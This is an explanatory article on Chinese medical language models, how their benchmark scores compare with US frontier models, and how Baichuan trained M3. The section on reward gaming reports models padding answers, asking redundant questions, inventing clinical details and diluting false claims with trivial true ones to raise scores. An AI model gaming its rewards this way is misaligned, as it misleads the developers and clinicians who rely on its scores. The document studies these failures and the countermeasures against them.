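# Chinese large language models in medicine and how they are compared with US frontier models

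## The models being compared and the terms used

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. Since 2023, companies, universities and health authorities in China have built such models for medicine or put general ones to medical use. Hospitals and health apps now use them to question patients, draft records and explain test results. Papers and press releases tend to rank these models, usually against American models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To judge such a ranking, a reader has to know which models it includes, how old each was when tested, and who set and marked the test.

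### Terms for the models

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models available at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, so outperforming it in 2026 doesn't show that a medical model matches current frontier models.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, often billions of them. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machines, which appeals to hospitals because patient records can then stay on site. Companies mostly call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. DeepSeek, for example, licenses its parameters openly but not its training data.

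A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters. For a *mixture of experts*, the number of active parameters also matters, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), which reduces computation. Ant Group, the company behind the Alipay payment app, publishes open models under the name inclusionAI. The model card for its largest medical model, *LingSante-3.1-flash*, lists 560 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for each token. That is under 5% of the model, but the machine still has to hold all of it in memory. Le Fil IA's *Ant Group publie LingSante-3.1-flash, un modèle MoE à poids ouverts* (2026), a news item written by AI agents, gives the reference set-up as eight Nvidia H200 data-centre processors. According to Baichuan, its 32-billion-parameter medical model, Baichuan-M2, fits on a single RTX 4090, a graphics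 card for gaming PCs, if the user stores the parameters at lower precision.

*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that scored higher. *Baichuan-M2* (Baichuan-M2 Team, 2025) describes a version in which the model interviews simulated patients and other software scores the interviews.

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a drug dose that no guideline contains. *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) counts hallucinations by splitting each answer into single claims, which a search program checks against medical sources and labels supported, refuted or uncertain. A hallucination rate therefore depends on how finely the software divides the answer and what evidence it can find.

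An *agent* is a model set up to plan steps, use tools and keep records instead of only answering a prompt. For example, a chatbot can explain a blood result that a patient types in, while an agent might fetch the patient's earlier results, search the relevant guideline and write a note for the doctor.

### Terms for the tests

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many medical benchmarks consist of examination questions. In China, these often come from the *CNMLE* (Chinese National Medical Licensing Examination), which doctors there must pass. The American counterpart is the *USMLE* (United States Medical Licensing Examination). Multiple-choice questions can be marked with only an answer key.

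Free-text answers are usually marked against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for one task. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes the company's two health benchmarks, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, as realistic health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Chinese developers rank their models on both, so their comparisons with OpenAI's models often use OpenAI's own benchmarks.

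The scoring rule in *Baichuan-M3* shows how a rubric becomes a number. Each criterion carries a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things the answer should not do. The score is

(weights of the criteria met − sum of all negative weights) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring signs).

Suppose a patient reports chest pain, and the rubric gives 8 points for advice to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, and −7 for recommending a painkiller without asking about other medicines. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but also recommends a painkiller without asking gets (8 − 7 + 7) ÷ 20, or 0.40. Without the painkiller recommendation, it gets 0.75. A blank answer gets 0.35 because it also avoids the 7-point penalty. Other rubrics use different formulas, so a 60 on one scale may not be equivalent to a 60 on another.

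When there are thousands of answers to mark, researchers usually use a *judge model*, a language model used in place of a human to check whether another model's answer meets each criterion. The judge may be a competitor's model. The Baichuan-M2 Team, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide whether machine-written criteria agreed with clinicians' criteria.

*Test settings* are the prompt, length limits, tools and other conditions under which a tester runs a model. Different settings can give the same model different scores. The Baichuan-M3 Team compare their model with "GPT-5.2-High", which is GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort turned up, among others, and they measure hallucinations with tools switched off. A doctor who uses GPT-5.2 at its default setting with web search on is using it under rather different conditions.

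*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If a revision website posts an old medical licensing exam with its answers, and a developer trains a model on that website, the model can score well on the exam by recall. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because few developers publish their training data.

### The Chinese models

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) sorts model families into closed general models, open-weight general models and biomedical specialists. It is also useful to divide the Chinese models by what a hospital would get: an unmodified general model, a general model further trained for medicine, or a service whose weights stay with the company.

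| Model | Maker | Date | Parameters | Weights | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General models used in medicine** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671bn, 37bn active | Open (MIT) | Anyone |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Preview April 2026, full release August 2026 | 1.6tn | Open (MIT) | Anyone |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235bn, 22bn active | Open (Apache 2.0) | Anyone |
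| **Medical models built on a general one** | | | | | |
| HuatuoGPT2 | Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, with partners | 2023 | 7bn, 13bn or 34bn | Open | Researchers |
| Baichuan-M2 | Baichuan | August 2025 | 32bn | Open | Hospitals with their own hardware |
| AntAngelMed | Zhejiang health authority, Ant, Anzhen'er | December 2025 | 100bn, 6.1bn active | Open (Apache 2.0) | Health professionals |
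| Baichuan-M3 | Baichuan | Early 2026 | 235bn | Open | Clinicians and patients in consultations |
| LingSante-3.1-flash | Ant | November 2026 | 560bn, 25bn active | Open (MIT) | Medical institutions |
| LingSante-3.1-air-VL | Ant | November 2026 | 124bn, 5.5bn active | Open (MIT) | Individual doctors |
| Spark Medical | iFlytek | October 2023, later updates | Undisclosed | Closed | Hospitals and doctors |
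| **Company systems without public weights** | | | | | |
| MedGPT | Medlinker | May 2023 | About 100bn, by the company's account | Closed | Patients in online consultations |

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, makes general-purpose models that came into medical use because they were capable, cheap to run and free to download. Testers compare Alibaba's Qwen with other models, and other developers build their own models on it. Baichuan, for example, built M2 on Qwen2.5-32B, then listed the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B among the models that M2 outscored.

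HuatuoGPT, named after a Han dynasty physician, is more a university research project than a product. HuatuoGPT-o1, a reasoning version from December 2024, comes in several sizes. Its developers built some of them on Qwen and others on Meta's Llama, so a Chinese medical model can have an American base.

Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, has moved furthest from general models towards medicine. It marketed M2 to hospitals that want to keep everything in-house, and Zhang (2025) reported its estimate that the hardware would cost about $1,400, roughly 1/57th of the cost of a two-machine installation of DeepSeek-R1. With M3, the company shifted its focus from answering questions to taking a patient's history. *Baichuan-M4* (Baichuan AI and Tsinghua University's THUBPM Group, 2026) presents M4, from June 2026, as a "coordinated medical agent system", in which a core reasoning model sits inside software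 that manages tools, long-term patient memory and cooperation between several agents. A parameter count therefore doesn't fully describe M4, and how its ranking compares with GPT-5.5's depends on whether the test covered the whole system or only the core model.

Ant builds its medical models on successive versions of its general Ling models. It made AntAngelMed with a provincial health information centre and a local medical AI company, according to MedAIBase's *AntAngelMed*. There's AI For That's directory entry, *AntAngelMed*, gives the release date as 20 December 2025 and the base model as Ling-flash-2.0. Ant next built Ling-3.0-flash-Sante, a model with 124 billion parameters, on the newer Ling-3.0-flash. The name comes from *santé*, French for health, as inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante* explains. LingSante-3.1-flash followed, based on Ling-3.1-flash. The distinction between the general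 and medical models is slight, since inclusionAI's *Ling-3.1-flash* already advertises the general model's performance on HealthBench Professional.

Of the two LingSante models, flash is meant for professional institutions, while the smaller air-VL is one a doctor could run on a laptop, according to 林's *评测成绩亮眼，为何医疗大模型还走不进医院* (2026), an article for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai. According to its card, inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL*, the smaller model takes text and images as input and is a research model, not a medical device. The flash model was already running in Afu, Ant's consumer health app, on 23 November 2026, the day the company announced the release of the model's weights, according to 第一财经's *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型 LingSante-3.1-flash* (2026).

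iFlytek, a speech-recognition company from Hefei, built Spark Medical on its general Spark model but keeps the weights, so in practice a hospital gets it on the same terms as a closed service. Medlinker, which runs an online hospital, offers MedGPT in that way too. JD Health, the medical arm of the retailer JD.com, has built its model Jingyi Qianxun into its own pharmacy and consultation business. An advertising feature, 第一财经's *埋头干大事，京东健康的AI引擎渐入佳境* (2026), describes an engine for it that turns cancer guidelines into executable code and generates treatment advice by running that code. If it works as described, a comparison with a chatbot would be setting two quite different kinds of software side by side.

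### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Chinese medical models began to appear within weeks of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In April, researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology published BenTsao, which they made by training a small Llama model on Chinese medical questions and answers. HuatuoGPT and MedGPT followed in May and Spark Medical in October. (BenTsao was at first called HuaTuo, and *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* counts it and HuatuoGPT as one family, though different universities made them.)

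On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its MIT licence allows almost any use, so a hospital could run a general model close to the frontier on its own servers without asking permission. OpenAI published the HealthBench benchmark that May, and Chinese developers soon adopted it for their medical model launches. Baichuan announced M2 in August, within days of GPT-5, and new medical models have followed every few months.

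The table sets the main American models beside the Chinese ones of the same period.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Chinese models used in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July) | Gemini 1.0 (December) | BenTsao, HuatuoGPT, MedGPT, Spark Medical |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1 (December) | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February) | HuatuoGPT-o1, DeepSeek-V3 |
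| First half of 2025 | o3 (April) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude Opus 4 (May) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 |
| Second half of 2025 | GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude Opus 4.1 (August), Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Baichuan-M2, AntAngelMed |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Baichuan-M3, Baichuan-M4, DeepSeek-V4 preview |
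| Second half of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek-V4 full release, LingSante-3.1 |

Models in the same row are close enough in age for a roughly fair comparison. A 2026 paper that compares a new Chinese model with GPT-4o is comparing it with a two-year-old model. Sometimes the Chinese models are the outdated ones. The benchmark *ClinicalMC* (June 2026) tests HuatuoGPT2, which dates from 2023, and Baichuan-M2, although Baichuan had released M3 months earlier.

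The American models in the table are all general, while many of the Chinese models had extra medical training. American companies mostly sell health products built on their general models, and the Baichuan-M3 Team cites ChatGPT Health and Claude in Healthcare as examples. Google's MedGemma, an open-weight medical model that *ClinicalMC* also tests, is an exception.

Companies usually compare their new models with current rivals in their announcements. For M3, Baichuan chose GPT-5.2, then about two months old. For M4, it chose GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and claimed first place in the world on HealthBench. *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (杨, 2026) reported this from the company's own channel on 22 June. Nine days earlier, iFlytek's supporters had announced a victory over GPT-5.5 in *刚刚，GPT-5.5被中国纯血AI反超了！* (新浪网, 2026), whose headline refers to a "pure-blooded" Chinese AI.

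Models remain in use after such claims go out of date. On 27 November 2026 Baichuan signed an agreement with the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, and M4 became the base model of Shandong province's health AI platform, according to 新浪网's *百川医疗增强大模型正式接入“山东省医疗健康人工智能服务平台”* (2026). By then the June ranking was five months old, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each released a new generation of models.

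LingSante-3.1-flash, which came out four days before that agreement, was compared directly with the new generation of models. *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Ant ranked it second only to GPT-6 Astra on tests of professional medical behaviour. According to figures that Le Fil IA took from the model card, it scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional and well below Gemini 4 Argon on the InclusionMed-DxFiles benchmark.

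## How a general model is trained for medicine

Most Chinese medical models started as general models that a company or university trained further. *Baichuan-M3*, a paper Baichuan published in February 2026, describes this further training at length, including several ways it went wrong. The paper concentrates on reinforcement learning and doesn't name the underlying general model. M3 is a mixture of experts with 235 billion parameters, the same total as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, so M3 was probably built on that model. Baichuan disclosed more about the earlier steps in *Baichuan-M2*, its paper on the previous model.

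### Medical texts and worked examples

Baichuan built M2 on Qwen2.5-32B-Base, which Alibaba had trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The company also tried the newer Qwen3-32B, which was already trained to follow instructions, but further training was less stable and the earlier instruction training could lower performance.

Baichuan first continued the ordinary next-word training on medical textbooks, drug databases, recent treatment guidelines and patient records without identifying details. Software rewrote these texts to make them clearer, under instructions to add nothing that the source didn't support. It also inserted "thinking notes", which spell out the reasoning behind important conclusions. Training on medical text can make a model worse at other tasks, so Baichuan mixed medical, general and mathematical text in a ratio of 2:2:1. On the general and mathematical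 text, it also penalised M2 when its predictions moved away from the original model's.

The next stage was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Baichuan used 2 million examples, only about a fifth of them medical. The step-by-step reasoning in the examples came mainly from DeepSeek-R1, so M2 learned to reason partly by copying another company's general model. The medical examples covered work that exams tend to leave out, such as triage, record-writing, and conversations between a simulated doctor and a simulated patient.

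Baichuan began reinforcement learning with questions that have one correct answer, in mathematics and programming as well as medicine. The model improved clearly at diagnosis and treatment planning for complex cases, but less on questions of medical knowledge. Baichuan had expected this, since practice at reasoning doesn't supply missing facts. It next trained the model on open-ended questions graded with rubrics, and then on conversations with simulated patients. It reworked these two later stages for M3.

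### The simulated patient

M3's reinforcement learning has three stages. Baichuan first trains separate specialist models, then combines them into one, then trains the combined model further with the specialists as a guide. To practise taking a medical history, the model questions another language model that plays the patient, because real patients can't sit through many thousands of practice interviews.

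Baichuan gave M2's simulated patients personalities loosely based on the 16 Myers-Briggs types. An extrovert would ask about treatments unprompted, and a patient short of money would resist expensive ones. One program wrote the patient's replies, a second checked them against the case record, and a third decided when to end the conversation. Baichuan divided the work because a large model was too expensive to run throughout training, while a small one on its own revealed symptoms unasked, contradicted the record or failed to end the conversation.

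The assertive patients turned out to be a problem. They disrupted the consultation and made it hard to reproduce, so M3's simulated patient is passive and answers only what the doctor model asks. It has two modes:

- In 75% of cases the consultation starts from nothing. The simulator has a patient profile and rules of behaviour, and the doctor model has to find out what is wrong by asking.
- In the other 25% the doctor model joins a consultation that is already under way, at a point where the patient has just asked an anxious question, for example whether a stomach pain could be cancer. It has to answer and then pick up the history again.

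In the second mode, Baichuan gives the earlier conversation only to the doctor model, because the simulator would otherwise imitate the anxious style and stop being passive. The earlier conversation always ends with the patient's question, and in half of these cases questions also interrupt it earlier.

The change makes training more stable but somewhat less realistic. In three quarters of its practice, M3 questions a patient who never interrupts, changes the subject or mentions a worry unprompted. That should teach it to ask thorough questions, but it gets less practice with people who are difficult to interview.

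### Turning a checklist into a reward

The reward for an answer is its rubric score. A judge model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the weights of those criteria are added together. The sum of all negative weights in the rubric is then subtracted, and the result is divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The score lies between 0 and 1, however many criteria a case has.

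Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever. The rubric gives +10 for telling the parent to see a doctor that day, +5 for asking the baby's age, and −8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that sends the parent to a doctor but also recommends aspirin earns (10 − 8 + 8) ÷ 23 = 10/23, or 0.43. Without the aspirin, the same answer earns (10 + 8) ÷ 23 = 18/23, or 0.78. If it also asks the baby's age, it earns 1.

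During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the average is 0.60, the 0.78 answer becomes more likely and the 0.43 answer less likely. Only the differences matter, so the 8/23 that even a blank answer would get for avoiding the aspirin does no harm.

The method depends on good criteria and a reliable judge. For M2, medical experts decided what to assess, language models drafted criteria, and clinicians selected and weighted them. Baichuan then trained a model to write rubrics by itself. On 100 test cases, its rubrics matched the clinicians' 92.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 made the comparison and counted two criteria as matching if they had the same purpose, so the figure is evidence that the model covers the right topics, but not that it weights them as a doctor would.

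When Baichuan asked whether an answer met a negative criterion, such as "recommends aspirin", the judge often assessed whether the answer was good or bad instead of whether it contained the fault. In the fever example, this mistake would cut a safe answer's reward from 0.78 to 0.43. Baichuan fixed the problem by writing separate judging prompts for positive and negative criteria.

### Checking facts during training

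M2's rewards came mainly from rubrics, which can't list every false statement a model might make. Once M2 met the common criteria, it could gain a little more reward by adding rarer clinical details, some of them wrong. For M3, Baichuan added a second scoring program, the *fact verifier*, which runs alongside the rubric judge. It uses the company's method for counting hallucinations, which splits each answer into claims and has a search agent label them supported, refuted or uncertain.

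Each claim has to make sense on its own. "Metformin is usually the first drug for type 2 diabetes, and it can upset the stomach" becomes two claims, and in the second the program replaces "it" with "metformin". The program also drops duplicates and fragments too vague to check. If the model goes through the wrong options of a multiple-choice question, the verifier leaves them out, since repeating an option isn't asserting it.

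GPT-5 did this splitting well but was too slow to use during training, so Baichuan trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The small model finds 72.8% of the claims GPT-5 finds, compared with 30.5% for Qwen3-8B without the extra training. A version four times the size reached only 73.0%. More than a quarter of the claims GPT-5 would have found therefore go unchecked during training.

For each claim, the search agent searches clinical guidelines and similar sources until it has enough evidence for a verdict. One training step can produce thousands of claims, so Baichuan stores the verdicts and reuses them for claims that are identical or close in meaning. The share of claims with a stored verdict grew from under 40% to about 80%, and outside searches fell by about 85%.

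Baichuan acknowledges that this shortcut may lead the program to treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in dosage. A verdict on a 5 mg dose could then be applied to a 50 mg dose. The company relies on a later filtering step to deal with this, but that step also groups claims by similarity of meaning, so it isn't clear how it would tell the two doses apart.

### Penalising a single question

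Baichuan divides a consultation into four stages. For a patient who complains of tiredness, the model first asks about symptoms and history (*inquiry*). It then lists possible causes, perhaps anaemia, an underactive thyroid or depression (*differential diagnosis*), chooses tests, and finally gives a diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and the whole conversation so far carries over to the next stage. If a stage scores below a threshold, Baichuan discards that attempt so the model doesn't practise diagnosis from a bad history.

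A long interview raises another difficulty. If it ends in the right diagnosis after 20 questions, and two of the questions were repeats, one reward for the whole interview strengthens the repeats along with everything else. Baichuan's answer is a method called SPAR (Step-Penalized Advantage with Relative baseline). A checking program looks at every *turn*, meaning one exchange between patient and doctor, for faults such as repetition or a safety risk. Each type of fault has a multiplier between 0 and 1, and if a turn has several faults, only the most severe multiplier applies. The turn's training signal is

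(multiplier × score of the whole consultation − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose several practice consultations with the same patient average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and one of them scores 0.70. A faultless turn in that consultation gets (0.70 − 0.60) ÷ 0.10, or +1, so training makes it more likely. A turn that repeats a question has its score multiplied by about 0.1, so it gets (0.07 − 0.60) ÷ 0.10, or −5.3. Training strongly discourages it, although the consultation as a whole was better than average. A stiffly worded turn has a multiplier of about 0.9 and gets +0.3, only a little worse than a faultless turn.

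The group average leaves out the penalties. If it included them, a group in which every consultation was repetitive would have a low average, and the repetition would hardly be penalized. Dividing by the standard deviation also affects the order in which the model improves. Early in training, scores vary widely, so small faults of style make almost no difference, but they matter more as the scores converge.

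Baichuan compared SPAR with two simpler methods, using GPT-5 to rate the transcripts for repetition and logic. With a single reward for each consultation, rubric scores rose steadily, but so did the number of redundant questions. A general penalty for repetition reduced the redundancy, but the logic score fell sharply as the conversation became disjointed. SPAR greatly reduced repetition without damaging the logic. Baichuan ran the comparison itself and GPT-5 did the rating, so doctors might judge the differences differently.

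### How the model gamed its rewards

*Reward gaming*, or reward hacking, happens when training raises a model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The redundant questions are one example, because an interviewer who asks about everything ticks more items on the checklist.

M2's answers also tended to be long, because an extra paragraph might meet another criterion in the scoring rubric. Baichuan therefore added a bonus for brevity, equal to 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length in tokens. An answer of 400 tokens gets 0.20 and one of 1,600 gets 0.10. To keep M2 from writing short, poor answers, Baichuan gave the bonus only when the group's rubric scores were already high enough and the answer itself scored well within the group. In the company's tests on part of HealthBench, answers became shorter while scores kept rising.

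In the M3 paper, Baichuan reports that training on rubrics was still highly susceptible to gaming, which showed up as padding, defensive stock phrases and invented details. It attributes this to basing the rubrics only on the question. The criteria for a given question never changed, so the model could learn what kind of answer earned points. Baichuan had also removed a common safeguard from M2's training, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because it held back the growth of the reward.

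For M3, Baichuan kept a fixed core of criteria for each question and added others based on the model's recent answers. A program looks for answers that score well but have hidden defects, and drafts a criterion against each defect. For instance, if the model starts ending every answer with the same paragraph of disclaimers, a new criterion could penalise that paragraph. Human experts review the draft. The criterion takes effect only if the defect is common, and Baichuan retires it once the defect has almost disappeared. This limits gaming of the criteria but can't rule it out, because somebody has to notice a defect before a criterion can penalise it.

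Fact-checking also led to gaming. The obvious penalty is the share of an answer's claims that are false, but a model can lower that share without correcting anything. If 2 of 10 claims are false, adding ten true but trivial claims cuts the rate from 20% to 10%. The model can also write very short answers that avoid any claim that might be false, which makes it less useful.

Baichuan counters the dilution by grouping claims that mean the same thing and counting each group once. If the ten extra claims all restate one point, they count as one, and the rate is 2 in 11, or 18%. Baichuan also weights each claim by how closely it matches the sentences of the answer, so that errors in the main diagnosis should count more than errors in asides. The weighting looks weaker than the grouping because it uses the claim's highest similarity to *any* sentence. A trivial claim with a sentence to itself would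 match that sentence very well, so ten different claims that are true but trivial might still dilute an error.

To discourage overcautious answers, Baichuan applies the factual penalty only to answers that already do well on the rubric:

total reward = rubric reward + g × factual penalty

Here the factual penalty is a negative number, and g rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as the rubric reward goes from 0.75 to 0.95. At rubric rewards of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, g is about 0.08, 0.5 and 0.92. A weak answer is therefore penalized very little, even if it is full of false claims. Baichuan reasons that the model should first learn to answer well, and that penalizing false claims too early would interfere with this.

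The formula can give the worse of two answers a higher reward. If a fifth of the claims in each answer are false, one with a rubric reward of 0.90 ends up with 0.72, while one with 0.80 ends up with 0.78. This can only happen when more than about 8% of the weighted claims fail the check, and the finished M3 is below that level on Baichuan's own test.

The clearest evidence for the effect of the fact-checking rewards is an *ablation*, a test in which developers leave out one part of the training to see what it contributes. Baichuan ran it on the questions in OpenAI's HealthBench. GPT-5 split the answers into claims, and Baichuan's search agent checked the claims.

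| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain | Weighted hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| M3 without fact-checking rewards | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The fact-checking rewards cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain ones by 43%, but lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. In a separate run that started from an intermediate version of the model, Baichuan applied the simple penalty at the same strength to every answer. This reduced hallucinations by about as much but sharply lowered the HealthBench score. Without any factual penalty, the hallucination rate in that run rose to about 8%, which suggests that rubric training had been making the model less accurate as its score improved.

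The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less convincing. Baichuan reports the lowest hallucination rate for M3, but the checker refuted slightly fewer of GPT-5.2-High's claims. M3 has the lower weighted rate because each uncertain claim counts as half a hallucination, and M3 made fewer uncertain claims. The test's checker is also a more careful version of the program that supplied M3's training rewards, so Baichuan had trained M3 to satisfy a version of it, while OpenAI had not done this with GPT-5.2.

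Baichuan also probed the model to see whether its false claims reflected what it had learned. Of M3's refuted claims, 44.9% were consistent with the probes, meaning the model had learned something false and repeated it. That share was higher than before the fact-checking rewards, so the rewards seem to have mostly reduced the other kind of error, in which the model contradicts what it had learned. Baichuan describes the remaining errors as predominantly wrong knowledge, although 44.9% is less than half. Correcting wrong knowledge would require better training data or a model that looks things up before answering.

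### Combining the specialists

These rewards conflict with one another. A model trained to keep asking questions may do so even when the user only wants to know whether two drugs can be taken together. Baichuan therefore first trains three separate models from the same starting point: one for consultations, one for health advice, and a generalist for reasoning and following instructions.

The second stage is *distillation*, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the answers of others, its teachers. Here the teachers are the specialists, each writing answers in its own field. Each prompt usually has only one recorded answer, though many others would have been just as good. Suppose the consultation specialist gave the opening word of its answer a probability of 30%. Ordinary distillation would keep pushing the student's probability for that word well beyond 30%. Baichuan's version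 stops once the student's probability reaches the teacher's, which leaves more probability for other wordings.

Baichuan tested this by starting with the consultation specialist and adding the skills of the health advice specialist. It used the same training data and settings for both methods.

| Distillation method | ScanBench | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7 | 58.6 | 33.2 |
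| Baichuan's version | 73.5 | 61.1 | 38.5 |

On ScanBench, Baichuan's own consultation test, the methods retained the old skill equally well. Baichuan's version transferred the new skill better, especially on the difficult HealthBench questions.

In the third stage, the student writes its own answers to a mixture of tasks. It receives the usual rewards, plus a penalty for wording to which its teachers assign low probability. When the teachers disagree, for example when one would ask another question and the other would give advice, this kind of penalty favours choosing one response over blending the two. Baichuan can also use the finished model as the starting point for new specialists and repeat the process. The paper includes no ablation for the third stage, so how much that stage contributes to M3's scores is unknown.

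A known weakness of the technique, according to 杨 (2026) in *多教师LLM蒸馏新突破*, is that several teachers can require conflicting changes to the same parameters, so that improving one skill weakens another. The article describes a remedy from researchers at Ant, which records the directions of change that matter most for the skills already learned and removes the part of each new update that would interfere with them. Compared with standard distillation from several teachers, this method raised the average over three tasks by 2.54 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.09 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Both are small general models, and the skills were mathematics, reasoning and programming, so the result may not carry over to a large medical model.

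### What Ant discloses about LingSante

Ant's medical model, LingSante-3.1-flash, went through much the same training sequence as Baichuan's. Faisal lists the steps as pretraining on a mixture that includes medical text, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on specific tasks, and distillation from several teacher models. inclusionAI puts more emphasis than Baichuan on long tasks and evidence research. The model can take in up to a million tokens at once, which Faisal says is enough for long patient histories, guidelines and research papers in a single session.

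Two companies could follow the same four steps and reward quite different behaviour. In Baichuan's case, much depended on who wrote the criteria, how the judge interpreted them and what happened to false claims. Ant may have run into the same kinds of gaming as Baichuan, but a list of steps isn't enough to show whether it did.

### What medical training adds to the general model

The fairest way to measure the value of medical training would be to test the same model before and after it, under the same settings. Baichuan's ablations do this for single parts of the training, but the available comparisons for the whole process are less controlled.

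The M2 paper compares M2 on general tasks with Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size but not the one Baichuan started from. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, M2 scored 83.4 and Qwen3-32B scored 81.4. Both scored 72.9 on the 2025 AIME, and M2 led by 8.56 to 7.90 on a writing test. Medical training evidently didn't ruin M2's general abilities, but the comparison doesn't show how much it improved M2 at medicine.

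ScanBench provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for M3. On the part about recognising dangerous symptoms, where GPT-4.1 checked the transcripts, M3 scored 75.8 and Qwen3-235B scored 48.3. If M3 was built on Qwen3-235B, that is a large gain. But ScanBench rewards a doctor model for covering a checklist of points in an interview, and M3 was trained on very similar interviews with very similar rewards. The difference shows that the training achieved its aim, but it probably exaggerates the benefit for other medical work. The 5-point gap between M2 and M3 on HealthBench is no better a measure of the training's benefit, because M3 is also more than seven times as large as M2.

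The effect of medical training is easier to measure with LingSante. Ant released the weights of the general model in October 2026 (TechNode, *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model*, 2026) and those of the medical version in November, so anyone with the hardware can give both models the same questions, with the same prompts and the same judge, and compare the results.

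## Examination questions, language and national guidelines

The cheapest way to compare two models is to give them the same multiple-choice exam. A program sends each question with its options, reads the letter the model picks and checks it against an answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers, which readers can compare with the pass mark for human candidates.

The written CNMLE for clinical medicine has 600 questions in four units of 150, and candidates need 360 correct answers to pass. More than half a million people sit it each year. CMExam, a Chinese benchmark from 2023, contains questions from this exam. MedQA, from 2021, draws on licensing exams from several countries, but model comparisons mostly use its 1,273 English test questions. These come from the USMLE, so a Chinese model's MedQA score usually measures its knowledge of American medicine.

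One CNMLE question asks what characterises first-order elimination, in which the body removes a constant fraction of a drug per unit of time. DeepSeek-R1 chose the official answer, C, that the amount removed per unit of time falls. DeepSeek-V3 got no credit for choosing E, that the rate of elimination is related to the initial concentration in the blood. E is plausible, since a higher concentration does mean faster elimination at first, but multiple-choice scoring doesn't distinguish a nearly correct answer from a dangerous one.

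### Scores on Chinese examinations

In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context* (2025), researchers at Shandong University tested seven models on the whole 2023 CNMLE between August and October 2024. They asked the questions in Chinese, with default settings and no worked examples. Baichuan3-Turbo, an older general-purpose model, scored highest, with 86.7%, followed by GPT-4o with 83.8%. Baidu's ERNIE-3.5 scored 80.8%, Zhipu's GLM-4 79.3%, Moonshot's Kimi 76.3% and 01.AI's Yi-large-turbo 69.0%. Only Meta's Llama 3 70B failed, with 48.0%.

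Baichuan answered 17 more of the 600 questions correctly than GPT-4o, a lead that could be due to chance. Baichuan got 80 questions wrong and GPT-4o 97, including 35 that both missed. Baichuan therefore got 62 questions right that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o got 45 right that Baichuan missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in eight. The researchers also list Baichuan, Kimi and GLM-4 as able to search the internet, and GPT-4o as unable to, so Baichuan may have had access to published answers.

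The paper also proposes using Baichuan and GPT-4o together. If the models agree, the user accepts their answer, and if they disagree, a human decides. The paper puts the accuracy of this method at 94.2%, but that is the share of questions that at least one of the models got right. It assumes that the human is right every time the models disagree, and they would have disagreed on at least 107 questions.

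The largest test of DeepSeek on the CNMLE includes no American model. *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers every paper from 2004 to 2022, 11,400 questions in all. The researchers uploaded each unit as a PDF to DeepSeek's free website and asked for answers with explanations. R1 (May 2025 version) averaged 91.2% and V3 (March 2025 version) averaged 91.1%. R1, which reasons step by step, answered only 15 more questions correctly than V3.

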